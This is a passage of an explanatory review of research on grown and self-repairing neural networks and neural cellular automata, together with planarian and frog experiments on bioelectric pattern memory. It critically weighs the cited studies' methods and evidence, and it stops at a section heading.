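In one experiment they gave the program a purely structural goal, a "small-world" network, in which neurons form tight clusters but any two are only a few connections apart. The score was

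σ = (C / C_r) / (L / L_r)

where C measures how often a neuron's neighbours are connected to each other, L is the average number of connections between two neurons, and C_r and L_r are the same quantities in a comparable random network. A value above 1 counts as small-world, and the grown network reached about 1.27. It had no task to perform. The pole-balancing network, by contrast, could have any structure that kept the pole up.

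Every neuron runs the same program, so neurons with identical states behave identically. Nisioti, Plantec and colleagues (2024) found in *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control* that, without countermeasures, the states became identical within the first few growth steps, and the weights then exploded or shrank almost to zero. They gave each initial neuron a fixed label that its descendants inherit, much like the private codes in EngramNCA. They also had each neuron that acted block its neighbours from taking similar actions for two steps. In separate measurements without labels, this blocking helped keep the neurons diverse.

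Nisioti and colleagues found that programs without the labels made no progress on any of four simulated control tasks, while programs with them learned all four. But a one-step encoding that calculated each weight directly from unique neuron labels did about as well, with no significant difference between the two, and they found no benefit from growing the network over time. They trained each method only three times, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

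### Rewiring with experience

The networks described so far are fixed once they have grown. *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) lets development continue while the network runs. At every step, its lifelong developmental program can change weights and add or remove connections based on the neurons' activity and the latest reward. The number of neurons stays constant.

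In one task, an agent moves along a strip of five squares and can detect only its own position. Food lies at one end and sometimes moves to the other. Most of the evolved agents went to the end where they had last found food, and tried the other end if the first was empty. In one agent, connections formed to the output neuron for the rewarded direction and disappeared from the neuron for the other direction. When Plantec and colleagues froze the network after its initial development, it could no longer adapt when the food moved.

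The benefit of rewiring depended on the task. In pole balancing, networks that could only change their weights failed, while some that could also rewire did well. On a double pendulum, rewiring made no significant difference in most conditions, and when the network started fully connected, average performance was better without rewiring. Some networks received 100 steps of random input before the task began, and after evolution they could balance the pole on their first attempt. Development can therefore produce a working structure before the network receives any reward.

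*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* tests a simpler rule on networks grown by MorphoNAS, whose genome has 54 numbers. After growth, each weight w between two neurons with activities xᵢ and xⱼ changes at every step by

Δw = η xᵢ xⱼ − λw

where η is the learning rate and λ makes weights decay. With a negative η, connections between neurons that are active together become weaker. The researchers grew 50,000 networks from random genomes, and 95.3% of them balanced a pole for fewer than 200 of 500 steps on average. Networks that already managed 350 to 450 steps gained about 61 when each used its own best settings. A negative η usually worked better for them. But the best single setting for all of them lost 86% of that gain.

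The researchers also doubled gravity partway through a run. Even when the weights could change only after that point, the same group of networks gained about 60 steps, which the researchers call "genuine within-lifetime adaptation". The rule, however, receives no reward. The researchers tried 22 settings for each network under the doubled gravity and counted the best result, so some of the information about how to cope came from their search. A stricter test would be to choose the settings first and then make a change that played no part in choosing them. When evolution had to find the settings along with the genome, plasticity did not improve fitness.

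### Whether repairing the structure preserves the task

A cellular automaton can also act as the controller itself, so researchers can damage its structure and measure its task performance at the same time. *Towards Self-Organized Control* (Variengien, Pontes-Filho and colleagues, 2021) was an early example, in which the automaton balanced a pole on a moving cart. Eight cells of a 32 by 32 grid received the inputs, two each for the cart's position, the cart's speed, the pole's angle and the pole's speed. After 50 to 60 updates, the program read two output cells and pushed the cart towards the side with the higher value. Training used a pool and damage, as for the lizard, but the score depended mainly on the two output cells, and there was no target picture.

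The grid still settled into a stable arrangement within about 50 steps and returned to it after damage. Three separately trained automata settled into three different arrangements, so the task didn't require any particular one. Each arrangement was an attractor that nobody had specified.

Without damage, the automaton kept the pole up for 13,273 steps on average. Overwriting part of the grid after every second reading, on average, reduced this to 2,598. When damage could occur at any moment, the average fell to 392, even though damage was half as frequent. In that condition, damage could hit the output cells just before the program read them. The pole kept falling while the grid regained its shape, and a few wrong pushes could end the run. These scores don't show whether a repaired grid controls the pole as well as an undamaged one. To find out, an experimenter could let the grid recover,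 set the pole upright again and compare its scores with those of an undamaged grid.

Variengien and colleagues also permanently removed both cells that received the cart's position. The grid settled into a different arrangement but kept much of its performance, balancing the pole for 3,927 steps on average.

In a more extreme example, the HyperNCA experiments, Najarro and colleagues evolved one rule to grow controllers for three robot bodies in succession. After 10 steps, the controller scored 1,329 on an intact robot. After 20 more, it scored 1,343 on a robot with one front leg and one back leg damaged, but only 21 on the intact robot. The first controller was a temporary stage of growth rather than an attractor. The rule received no information about the damage, so the weights would have changed in the same way and at the same times if the legs had stayed intact.

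A change that helps a system form a target structure may also make it worse at a task. In *BraiNCA*, Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2026) added connections between distant cells to a neural cellular automaton. These connections cut the average training time from 658 to 454 episodes when the automaton had to form a smiling face, but lowered the share of successful training runs from 84.3% to 77.4% when it had to steer a lunar lander. Without the added connections, a T-shaped layout with a separate zone for each of the four possible actions raised that share to 88.4%.

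Pio-Lopez and colleagues suggest that the wiring pattern for the lander may have been too simple. Another possible reason is that every cell in the lander task received all the lander's readings, while cells in the face could get information about distant parts only through other cells. The abstract describes the new design as more "damage-tolerant", but "robustness" in the lander results means the share of training runs that succeeded. The paper doesn't report what happens after cells are damaged in either experiment.

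### Whether a short genome forces general solutions

Many animals can do complicated things soon after birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that the genome encodes most animal behaviour, so the wiring behind that behaviour must be compressed to fit in the genome, a constraint called the genomic bottleneck. Najarro and colleagues put the human genome at about one gigabyte and the brain at 10¹⁵ synapses. Even at one bit per synapse, a list of the connections would take 125,000 gigabytes.

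This calculation is good evidence that the genome contains rules for building a brain rather than a list of connections. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in artificial networks and obtained the compression results described earlier. They also claim that the bottleneck improves generalisation, because a short genome has no room for details that matter only in particular situations.

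A short genome can specify only a small fraction of all possible networks, but those networks need not be the general ones. That depends on which networks the growth process tends to produce. For example, a random-number generator can fill a million weights from a 32-bit seed, and the resulting network would have a very short description but no useful regularity.

The length of the genome also depends on what one counts as part of it. In *Meta-Learning an Evolvable Developmental Encoding*, Montero, Plantec and colleagues (2024) grew mazes from genomes of eight letters in a four-letter alphabet, or 16 bits. But a trained neural cellular automaton builds the maze from these letters, and its weights contain much of the information about mazes.

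Direct tests of generalisation are scarce. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, limited the number of learning rules that a network's connections could use. They expected this to help the network cope better with changed environments, but the networks performed poorly. Palm and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the rules and assigning them to connections at the same time, so the result doesn't refute the hypothesis. They also mention parallel work that successfully reduced the number of rules by merging similar ones.

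*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with compression. The networks read a stream of 0s and 1s and reported, for every length n up to N, whether the last n digits contained an odd number of 1s. The network gained a module for each additional length. Each module had 80 neurons, so training the links between neighbouring modules directly means learning 6,400 weights for every new module. Hamidi and colleagues instead trained a small generator that takes the index numbers of two neurons and a module and returns a weight. The generator's size hardly increased with N, and networks with generated weights and networks with directly trained weights both reached N = 40.

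The generated weights withstood random noise better when modules had fewer than 60 neurons. But the two kinds of weights differed in scale and received noise of the same absolute size, so the noise would have affected the generated weights proportionally less if they were larger. The experiment also doesn't show that the generator found a rule that extends to longer sequences. The generator learns a separate set of numbers for each module, so training hasn't determined the links to a module the generator has never had to produce.

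MorphoNAS provides evidence for a more modest benefit of growth, which seems to make working networks more common. Of the networks it grew, 4.7% balanced a pole for at least 200 steps, compared with 0.56% of random networks that had the same numbers of neurons and connections as the successful grown ones. However, the two groups also drew their weights from different distributions, and balancing one pole doesn't show that the networks generalise.

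### Whether a short genome makes a network understandable

The seven-number CPPN is easier to understand from its numbers than from the weights they determine, because each term depends on a distance that one can picture and the weights follow in a single step. Growth makes the connection between numbers and weights less direct. Najarro and colleagues mention a conjecture that biological development has "computational irreducibility", meaning that nobody can predict its outcome without running every step. If it does, even a short genome would not let anyone predict the network without growing it.

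Finding regularity in a network's weights doesn't explain what the network does. Hamidi and colleagues could reconstruct each of their generated 80 by 80 weight matrices with 90% accuracy from at most seven simple patterns. This shows which weights vary together but not how a module keeps track of the digits, and they leave that analysis to future work.

The cart-pole automaton has only 1,854 trained parameters. Variengien and colleagues tried to trace how it works by changing one input at a time and mapping which cells responded. In one automaton, information seemed to flow mainly to the right, which fitted the finding that inputs on the right mattered least. In another, the cells varied so much even with unchanged inputs that the map was hard to interpret. Plantec and colleagues struggled to draw general conclusions about their lifelong programs because the learning mechanisms varied greatly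 between training runs.

Networks grown by the same process can still differ in important ways. In the plasticity study, using one setting for all the grown networks lost far more of the possible gain than the 40% lost when random networks with similar scores shared a setting. A researcher who found the best learning rate for one grown network would therefore know little about the best rate for the next.

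One way to test whether we understand a genome is to change one number in it and predict the effect before growing the network. In the CPPN example, changing all the 3s to 6s while keeping their signs halves the width of the region each input neuron excites. Predicting how a robot with that network would move also requires knowing what the rest of its controller does with those signals.

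## Animal experiments on bioelectric pattern memory

Biologists infer an animal's target anatomy by disturbing the animal and watching what it rebuilds, because nobody specified the target and an animal has no weights to read. Planarian flatworms suit this work because they regrow from small pieces. According to *Modeling Planarian Regeneration*, researchers have documented almost every conceivable cut, and most of the pieces became complete worms. Levin's laboratory has argued from experiments on planarians and frogs that a pattern of voltages stores part of the target anatomy, and that experimenters can alter this pattern without changing the genome.

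### How cells produce a voltage pattern

A cell's resting voltage depends on the concentrations of ions inside and outside it, and on how easily each ion crosses the membrane. *Membrane potential drives the exit from pluripotency and cell fate commitment* uses the standard formula, the Goldman-Hodgkin-Katz equation. With only potassium (K) and sodium (Na), at 25 °C, it is

V = 25.7 mV × ln[ (P_K K_out + P_Na Na_out) / (P_K K_in + P_Na Na_in) ]

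where P is the membrane's permeability to each ion. Suppose the potassium concentration is 5 outside and 140 inside, and the sodium concentration is 145 outside and 12 inside. If only potassium can cross, the voltage is −86 millivolts. If sodium crosses 5% as easily as potassium, it is −63, and if both cross equally easily, it is close to zero. Opening sodium channels therefore depolarizes the cell, which means that its voltage becomes less negative. Opening more potassium channels hyperpolarizes it, making the voltage more negative.

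Gap junctions connect cells electrically. When a junction opens between a cell at −20 millivolts and one at −60, current flows and brings the two voltages closer together. Well-connected tissue therefore tends towards a single voltage, while closed junctions allow neighbouring regions to keep different ones. Durant, Lobo and colleagues (2016), in *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, add that some ion channels respond to voltage themselves, which creates feedback. If depolarization opens a channel that lets in more positive ions, a briefly depolarized cell can stay depolarized, while an identical neighbour stays at its original voltage. A short treatment could therefore leave a lasting electrical difference without changing the DNA.

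Voltage affects genes and growth through chemical intermediaries. One route involves calcium, which enters cells through voltage-sensitive channels, and mTOR, a protein that regulates growth. Durant and colleagues list others, including the movement of serotonin between cells and enzymes that respond directly to voltage. To find the genes involved, *Genome‐wide analysis reveals conserved transcriptional responses downstream of resting potential change* depolarized cells in frog embryos with two very different channels. A gene that responds to both is more likely responding to the voltage than to a side effect of one channel.

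Most of the planarian experiments use octanol, an alcohol that blocks gap junctions. Gap junctions carry small molecules as well as electrical current, so an effect of octanol shows that communication between cells matters, but not that the important signal is electrical.

### Planarians that regrow two heads

When a planarian is cut in two, cells that were neighbors build a tail on one side of the cut and a head on the other. Neuhof, Levin and Rechavi (2016), in *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, conclude that a cell's position cannot determine what it builds, so the wound must get information from the rest of the fragment.

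Octanol interferes with this information. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* describes the usual procedure for *Dugesia japonica*. Fragments spend three days in a weak octanol solution (127 micromoles per litre), and a regrown worm counts as two-headed if it has at least one eye at each end. Surgery alone doesn't produce two-headed worms. In a drug-screening study, *A Novel Biological Activity of Praziquantel Requiring Voltage-Operated Ca2+ Channel β Subunits*, more than 1,000 untreated trunk fragments all grew a head at the front and a tail at the back.

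When experimenters later cut the two-headed worms in plain water, the worms regrow two heads, and they do so again in further rounds of cutting. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues note in *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015) that octanol becomes undetectable within a few hours of washing and doesn't alter the worm's DNA sequence. The drug is therefore no longer acting on the tissue, and the worms pass the part of the setpoint test that concerns lasting change.

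They don't pass all of it, because the treatment changed the worm's body as well as a setpoint. A trunk cut from a two-headed worm comes from an animal with head tissue at both ends, so its current anatomy could be the only record of what to regrow, as it was for Stovold's geckos.

### Worms that look normal but regenerate unpredictably

A 2017 study led by Fallon Durant of Tufts University found that worms can regrow a different anatomy from the one they have. According to the Allen Institute, 25% of fragments treated with octanol grew two heads and 72% grew one. The researchers first assumed that octanol had failed to affect the one-headed worms. But when they cut these worms again, the pieces produced two-headed and one-headed worms in the same ratio as before.

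Some pieces of the one-headed worms grew two heads, so the worms had changed in a way that their visible anatomy did not show. The study found no difference between these worms and ordinary ones in tissue structure, the activity of key polarity genes or the distribution of stem cells. It concluded, in a passage that The Scientist quotes, that the altered plan is "stored in seemingly normal planaria via global patterns of cellular resting potential". Durant added that reversing the bioelectric signals can undo the change.

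The worm experiments are the best evidence in animals for a hidden state that determines what a body will rebuild, but it is less clear that the state describes a target. A thermostat set to 23 degrees heats the room to 23 every day, whereas these worms have a one-in-four chance of growing a second head. They behave as if they were close to a tipping point between growing one head and two, where small differences between fragments decide the result. Nobody can predict what a particular fragment will do, only the proportion of two-headed worms in a large group.

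The case that voltage stores the pattern also depends on which alternatives the study ruled out. Neuhof and colleagues list other ways planarian tissue could carry information through regeneration, including small RNA molecules, chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA, and gradients of signalling molecules. A normal result for a few key genes doesn't exclude these. Neuhof and colleagues also define memory broadly, as a lasting change that alters later responses. By that definition, the worms have a memory whatever carries it, and whether or not they compare their bodies with a stored plan.

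### Heads that resemble other species

Emmons-Bell and colleagues gave the same three-day octanol treatment to fragments of another planarian, *Girardia dorotocephala*, which has a pointed head with two long projections called auricles. After seven more days in water, many of the more than 243 fragments had grown heads of a different shape. Some were rounded like those of *Schmidtea mediterranea*, some were triangular like those of *D. japonica*, and a few had the thick neck and cat-like auricles of *Polycelis felina*. Fragments in plain water always grew the normal shape, as did fragments in hexanol, a similar alcohol that doesn't block gap junctions effectively. Octanol did not change the head shape of uncut worms.

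The resemblance to other species is uneven. Emmons-Bell and colleagues sorted the heads by appearance, then measured the distances between average shapes after removing differences in size and rotation. The cat-like heads were 0.09 from real *P. felina* and 0.38 from normal *G. dorotocephala* heads that had also regrown for ten days. The triangular heads were 0.14 from both real *D. japonica* and the normal regrown heads. The rounded heads were closer to real *D. japonica* (0.17) than to *S. mediterranea* (0.22), the species they were supposed to resemble. Brain shape and stem cell distribution did match the assigned species, in groups of four to eight worms.

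A dye that glows more brightly in depolarized tissue showed that the treated worms had more separate voltage regions than normal worms, even ten days after the cut. The number was higher whichever kind of head the worms had grown. The measurement showed a lasting electrical disturbance, but it did not identify a distinct voltage pattern for each kind of head.

The new head shapes didn't last either. By day 30, the triangular heads had become indistinguishable from normal ones, and the rounded heads had become more triangular. These worms remodelled themselves without being cut again, as did the headless planarians that regained a head weeks later. Octanol had therefore disturbed growth without rewriting the target for head shape, which must have survived in some part of the worm that the drug hadn't permanently changed. So the experiment is better evidence that the target persists than that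 it can be rewritten.

Emmons-Bell and colleagues also built a computer model in which fixed cells release a repellent substance and mobile cells move away from it until they push against the edge of the head. Silencing different groups of fixed cells, and softening part of the edge, produced all four head shapes. No simulated cell stored a head shape, but the modellers chose the starting arrangement so that silencing cells would produce the required heads. The model shows that local interactions could be enough to produce the shapes, but it does not show that worms use these particular interactions.

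### Displaced faces and misplaced eyes in frogs

Experimenters have disturbed the positions of the eyes, nostrils and mouth in tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. These "Picasso tadpoles" still developed into frogs with largely normal faces. *Bioelectric networks* emphasizes that the organs took new paths and travelled different distances to reach their places. If each organ had moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the frogs' faces would have been disordered too.

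The experiment changed the starting arrangement of the face but not the target, so it can't show that the target is rewritable. It does show that the normal face has a large basin of attraction, meaning that tadpoles can reach it from many abnormal arrangements. The tissue might compare the whole face with a stored plan, or each organ might follow local cues until it reaches the right surroundings. Some facial defects persist, however. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* studies these defects and notes that earlier work left unclear how tadpoles detect a defect and start to correct it.

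A voltage pattern called the "electric face" is a better candidate for a template. It appears in the embryo before the facial organs do and marks where they will form. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* reports that changing this pattern with drugs, light-controlled channels or added ion channels changes the face in predictable ways. This is evidence that the electric face is a prepattern, in the sense used for cellular automata. To show that it is also a setpoint, experimenters would have to alter the pattern, let the new face form, injure that face and see whether the tissue rebuilt the altered version.

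Voltage also helps determine where eyes form. *Neurally Derived Tissues in Xenopus laevis Embryos* (Pai, Vandenberg and colleagues, 2012) found that strong hyperpolarization marks the regions that will become eyes, usually on the right side first. Adding a depolarizing channel to both sides mainly affected the right eye. In earlier work from the same laboratory, however, a depolarizing channel produced well-formed eyes in other parts of the animal, so eye formation doesn't depend simply on more negative voltage. The voltage difference between neighbouring regions may matter more than the voltage of any one cell.

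These misplaced eyes are weak evidence for a stored target. An eye has a lens, a retina and many cell types, and a change in voltage doesn't specify their arrangement. The cells must already have a program for building an eye, and the voltage change is one of several triggers that can start it. *Xenopus laevis as a model for ophthalmic development and disease research* describes experiments in which researchers transplanted tissue with added gene-regulating proteins to various parts of the embryo, where it formed organized, functional eye-like structures.

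Regrown limbs fit the same explanation. Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* reports that a brief change in voltage led frogs to regrow legs with toes and toenails, although the applied change contained no information about toes. The drug monensin, which lets sodium into cells, produces a tail in a tadpole but a leg in a young frog, so the difference must come from the tissue itself.

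### The molecular account of head and tail

Most planarian biologists explain whether a wound regrows a head or a tail by the action of Wnt proteins, whose signal is strong at the tail end. In the cells that receive this signal, a protein called β-catenin passes it on to the genes. At a forward-facing wound, Notum and several other proteins block the Wnt signal. This allows a head to grow, according to *A functional genomics screen in planarians reveals regulators of whole-brain regeneration*.

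Changing this pathway has strong and predictable effects. Durant and colleagues' review describes worms that grew two heads, or heads all around the body, when researchers reduced β-catenin. When researchers removed proteins that normally keep β-catenin low, worms grew two tails. Researchers can therefore choose between these outcomes in advance, which gives them more control than octanol does.

The pathway can also explain much of the octanol result. If the drug prevents the rear wound from receiving or maintaining a strong Wnt signal, a head grows there. The worm then has head tissue at both ends, which could keep the signal low at both ends after another cut. On this account, the body has switched between two stable chemical states and doesn't need a separate description of a two-headed worm. Planarians occasionally reach the same state without experimental treatment. *Bipolarity in planarians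 is not induced by space travel* cites a report of four two-headed worms in a single culture of *G. dorotocephala*.

The normal-looking worms are harder to explain this way, because the polarity genes the researchers examined were active in the normal pattern. But genes that are normally active before a cut can still respond abnormally to it. Comparing gene activity in the hours after a cut, when the wound commits to a head or a tail, would be a better test than comparing it in intact worms.

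Voltage and Wnt may also act in the same pathway. Praziquantel, a drug used against parasitic flatworms, made planarian fragments grow two heads after 48 hours of exposure, and the effect required part of a voltage-sensitive calcium channel. This is consistent with voltage changing calcium levels, which then change the worm's polarity. If so, it is unclear which step in the pathway maintains the memory after the treatment ends. Durant's remark that the change can be undone electrically favours voltage, since a separate chemical memory might survive the return to a normal voltage. But the electrical treatment might reset the chemical state too.

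Nerves complicate both accounts. *Looking for keys in model organisms* (Rorot, 2026) describes a 2010 experiment from Levin's laboratory in which researchers removed the tail and part of the body from worms, then treated them with octanol. Some worms also had their main nerve cords cut. Many grew a second or even a third head, at the rear or from the side. Signals from the existing head along the nerve cords could suppress new heads. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* proposes that the direction of the nerve cords also guides what a fragment regrows, and tests this with L-shaped cuts designed to redirect the nerves. A worm's direction could thus depend partly on the orientation of its remaining nerve fibres, and not only on a voltage pattern or a chemical switch.

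An experiment could separate these explanations by briefly reducing β-catenin to produce two-headed worms, letting β-catenin recover, and cutting the worms again. If they kept regrowing two heads, having two heads would be enough to maintain the state, whatever had caused it. If they returned to one head while octanol-treated worms did not, octanol must have caused a lasting change besides the second head.

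### Whether to describe tissue as a cognitive agent

Levin's group describes these results in terms of memory, decisions and goals. This work belongs to the field of basal cognition, which studies such capacities in organisms and tissues with simple nervous systems or none. Durant and colleagues reasoned that brains use ion channels, gap junctions and neurotransmitters for memory and goal-directed behaviour, and that regenerating planarian tissue also integrates information over long distances and acts until it reaches a particular end state. They therefore looked for the same components in regeneration.

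Rorot, a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, examines what this kind of reasoning can establish. When biologists use a worm as a model of information processing, they first interpret some of its properties, such as cell voltages, as informational states. They then need a "key", a set of rules for translating findings about the worm into claims about another system, such as a brain. Rorot argues that in basal cognition both the interpretation and the key are still sketches. The informational states of planarian cells are placeholders, because nobody has yet worked out in detail which voltage carries which information.

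This creates a risk of circular reasoning. Suppose a researcher calls a voltage pattern "memory" because brains store memories electrically, and then cites the worm as evidence that memory in brains is decentralized. The worm adds no evidence about brains, because the researcher borrowed the idea of memory from them. Rorot's rule is that a property taken from the target of a model can't support conclusions about that target without independent evidence.

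Rorot also warns against assuming that a function belongs to one identifiable structure. A structure can do several jobs at once, and other parts may contribute unnoticed because they are always present. Both problems arise in the octanol experiments. Gap junctions carry molecules as well as current, and an ordinary worm's nerves, muscles and chemical gradients are present in every experiment. Regeneration fails without normal gap junctions, but this doesn't show that the electrical network stores the plan.

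Rorot contrasts the planarian work favourably with "plant neurobiology", whose proponents compared the transport of a plant hormone with signalling between neurons. Critics replied that all cells share some features with neurons and that the structural evidence was weak. The planarian researchers went on to intervene directly, which can provide the independent support that an analogy lacks. In an earlier paper, *Counting with Cilia* (Rorot, 2022), he defends treating the development of body shape as a form of computation, but accepts that some systems need no such description. For example, a legged toy that walks down a slope without a motor is easier to explain through mechanics than through information about the slope.

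Levin argues in his 2022 framework that a cognitive description is justified if it suggests interventions that work. He adds that biologists can test his hypotheses about bioelectric networks without accepting his wider view that minds are everywhere.

This is a reasonable standard for choosing experiments. The comparison with brains did lead researchers to gap junctions, and the normal-looking worms were a real discovery. But an experiment's success doesn't confirm every description that inspired it. Octanol would have the same effect if the tissue were a switch with two stable states, so that description predicts the result about as well as "memory of a body plan" does. Unlike a two-state switch, a rewritable plan should let researchers who learn to write it specify new forms in advance and have the worm maintain them. So far, the lasting changes have been in the number of heads, which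 disturbances of the ordinary polarity system can also change.

### Direct, indirect and trigger encodings compared

A voltage pattern can relate to anatomy in three ways. A direct pattern looks like the anatomy it produces, as the electric face does. An indirect pattern guides a structure without resembling it. A trigger contains hardly any information and starts a program that the cells already have. *The Role of Bioelectrical Patterns in Regulative Morphogenesis* (2024), from Levin's laboratory, simulated all three. The paper discloses the laboratory's research agreement with Morphoceuticals, a company that hopes to use bioelectricity for tissue repair.

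The simulation adapts the French flag model in which cells receive feedback about their pattern through their energy. It gives each cell on a 9 by 9 grid a voltage that the cell's network can read but not change. The researchers designed the voltage patterns by hand, and evolution determined whether the cells used them. Organisms with a direct pattern had to rearrange a disordered tadpole face, while those with indirect patterns or a trigger had to form a flag.

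| Average score out of 100 | Direct pattern, face | Indirect patterns, flag | Trigger, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal development | 91 | 80 | 81 |
| Voltage pattern or trigger removed | 0 | 46 | 58 |
| Half of the pattern removed | – | 39 | – |
| Noise added to the pattern | – | 44 | – |
| New starting arrangements | 65 | 7 | – |
| Pattern rotated from the start | 83 | 33 | – |
| Pattern rotated after step 100 | 22 | 5 | – |

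The table can't show which encoding is better, because the direct pattern was used only for the face and the other two encodings only for the flag. The two tasks have different starting arrangements, cell types and scoring rules. Flag cells, unlike face cells, also receive the current score of their stripe. A fair comparison would evolve all three encodings on both tasks.

The rotation experiment is the closest to a setpoint test. When the researchers turned the voltage pattern by 90, 180 or 270 degrees during development, without changing the evolved network, organisms with a direct pattern built a correspondingly rotated face, as an experimenter could have predicted. However, the rotation probably also changed the energy the cells received, because they would have been scored against the rotated face. Rotation after step 100 mostly failed, even though the researchers restored the cells'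 energy first, so few organisms could rebuild a finished face.

A direct pattern makes the task fairly easy because each voltage corresponds to one cell type, so a cell can determine its type from its voltage without any information about the rest of the face. This explains why the organisms coped well with new starting arrangements but failed completely when the pattern disappeared. It also makes the organisms a poor model of a tissue that works out a large shape collectively.

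The paper reports that indirect patterns led to an "emergent robustness" to electrical disturbance, and suggests that this might be why they evolved. Its scores are evidence against that explanation, because organisms did no better on average when they lost half of the pattern, or received a noisy one, than when they lost all of it. If the pattern contained spare copies of the information, the remaining half should have helped. A simpler explanation is that many of these organisms had never depended much on voltage, and relied instead on their starting state, the feedback from their stripe or whatever their networks had acquired through evolution.

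### Antidepressants and regeneration

The same paper used its model to predict the effect of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which are prescribed for depression and anxiety. The researchers reasoned that if stress drives cells to correct errors, a drug that reduces anxiety might make regeneration less precise. To imitate such a drug, they took 20 organisms that had evolved to build a flag with a uniform voltage, stopped their cells from losing energy and hyperpolarized five random cells in each. The average score fell from 92.4 to 54.8.

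Most of that fall seems to come from the changed voltages rather than the missing stress. Development was hardly affected when the energy loss was removed and only one cell was hyperpolarized. The organisms had also evolved with one voltage throughout, so any other value was new to them, and a 5-millivolt change did as much harm as a 30-millivolt one.

The researchers cut the middle third out of *D. japonica* worms and kept the pieces in sertraline or fluoxetine, both SSRIs, for three days and then in water for a week. All of the more than 500 untreated pieces grew one head. Of 90 pieces treated with sertraline, 31% grew no head and 4% grew two. Of 155 pieces treated with fluoxetine, 17% grew no head and 8% grew two. The new heads looked normal.

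The difference from the untreated worms is far too large to be chance, and it is unusual for one drug to cause errors in both directions. According to the paper, treatments aimed at the Wnt pathway usually push all the worms the same way. But the result doesn't show that the cells had become less concerned about errors. SSRIs also change cell voltages and affect planarians in other ways, and a polarity switch near its tipping point would also produce both kinds of error. The prediction was only that regeneration would become less precise, and many harmful treatments might cause that. The researchers counted heads once, about ten days after the cut. Recutting the normal-looking worms in plain water would show whether the drugs had left a hidden change, as octanol did, or had only disturbed one round of growth.

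## Measuring activity inside a trained cellular automaton

Researchers can record every number in every cell of a trained automaton at every step, whereas a biologist who cuts a planarian can follow only a few of the signals that guide its regrowth. But a complete recording doesn't show which numbers, if any, represent a target and which merely change during repair.

### Small fluctuations in a finished lizard

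In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance in Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) trained eight automata to grow the lizard, each from different random starting weights, and studied them after growth had ended. Each finished lizard looked still, but its cells kept changing slightly. On a scale where colours run from 0 to 1, the average change per step was around 0.0001 across all cells and about 0.01 in the ten most active. These fluctuations continued when every cell updated at every step, so random updating doesn't explain them.

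Most of the fluctuation occurred in a few small regions near the lizard's outline and protruding parts. Masumori and colleagues call these regions "fluctuation cores". The cores lay in roughly the same places in all 16 channels, although the channels' average values formed very different maps. When the researchers disturbed one cell at a time and measured how badly the picture around it recovered, the error correlated more strongly with the size of the cell's values (r = 0.64) than with how much they fluctuated (r = 0.33), so the cores were not simply the lizard's most fragile parts.

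To follow the lizard as a whole, the researchers averaged the 16 channels in each living cell, producing a list of about 500 numbers per step. They then used UMAP, a program that plots each list as a point on a two-dimensional map and tries to keep similar states close together. When cells updated at least half the time, the lizard's path on the map stayed in a compact region and sometimes ran in loops. The researchers also compared the lists directly and found that the lizard repeatedly retraced stretches of its earlier path. After they erased a circle with a radius of 5 cells, the path jumped to a distant part of the map and came back over hundreds of steps.

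The map shows a return to the same region, but not necessarily to the same state, because it averages each cell's channels. Swapping values of 0.2 and 0.4 between two channels, for example, leaves the average unchanged. Kvalsund and Stovold kept the channels separate and found that some lizards looked fully repaired but had settled into a different cycle.

Masumori and colleagues relate the fluctuations to "homeochaos", an idea from Ikegami's earlier work with Kunihiko Kaneko, in which weak chaos keeps a complex system stable. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow. Their size after t steps is roughly

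δ(t) = δ(0) × e^(λt)

with λ above zero. Kvalsund and Stovold estimated the largest λ for each of three lizard automata and got 0, −0.005 and −0.009. At −0.009, a small difference halves about every 77 steps. These estimates give no sign of chaos, at least when every cell updates at once. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally classified the dynamics of their own automata.

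### Freezing small updates away from a wound

Damage changed cells well outside the wound, and some cells at middle distances changed most after a delay. To test whether small updates in distant cells help with repair, Masumori and colleagues erased a circle of radius 5 and drew a second circle around the same centre, with a radius from 5 to 20. Cells inside the second circle updated as usual, while outside it the program cancelled only updates whose average size across the 16 channels was 0.01 or less. The researchers then measured the colour error inside the wound, running ten trials per model at each radius.

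Repair was significantly worse than in unrestricted lizards at every radius up to 13. At radius 14, where the unrestricted zone contained about 74% of the living cells, the difference was no longer significant. Masumori and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on small updates across most of the lizard.

The experiment shows that distant cells affect the wound. At radius 13, every restricted cell was at least 8 cells from the wound's edge. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so the restricted cells must have affected the wound through a chain of unrestricted cells. But radius 14 isn't a natural boundary, because the test used only eight models and a larger sample might reveal smaller effects at larger radii.

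It is less clear that the distant cells coordinate the repair. The restriction removes much more than background fluctuation. At rest, even the most active cells usually stay below the threshold, so the restricted part of the lizard is almost frozen. After damage, the restriction also blocks slow corrections. Suppose a cell closes 5% of the gap between its current values and its proper ones at each step. Once the average gap has fallen to 0.2, the next update is 0.01. The program cancels this update, so the gap stays at 0.2. The restriction can also cancel a change of 0.15 in one channel, because the average over all 16 is then only about 0.009.

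Cells stuck at the wrong values also alter what their neighbours compute, and the error can spread as far as the wound. Poor repair might therefore result from the loss of many separate corrections, whether or not the timing of the fluctuations matters. To separate these explanations, the program could save each cell's small updates and apply their sum once it exceeded 0.01, so that the cells made the same total correction in fewer, larger steps. If repair recovered, the loss of accumulated corrections would explain the poor repair, but if it stayed poor, timing would probably matter too. Restricting an undamaged lizard would also be a useful control, since the restriction might spoil the picture without any wound.

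### Transfer entropy

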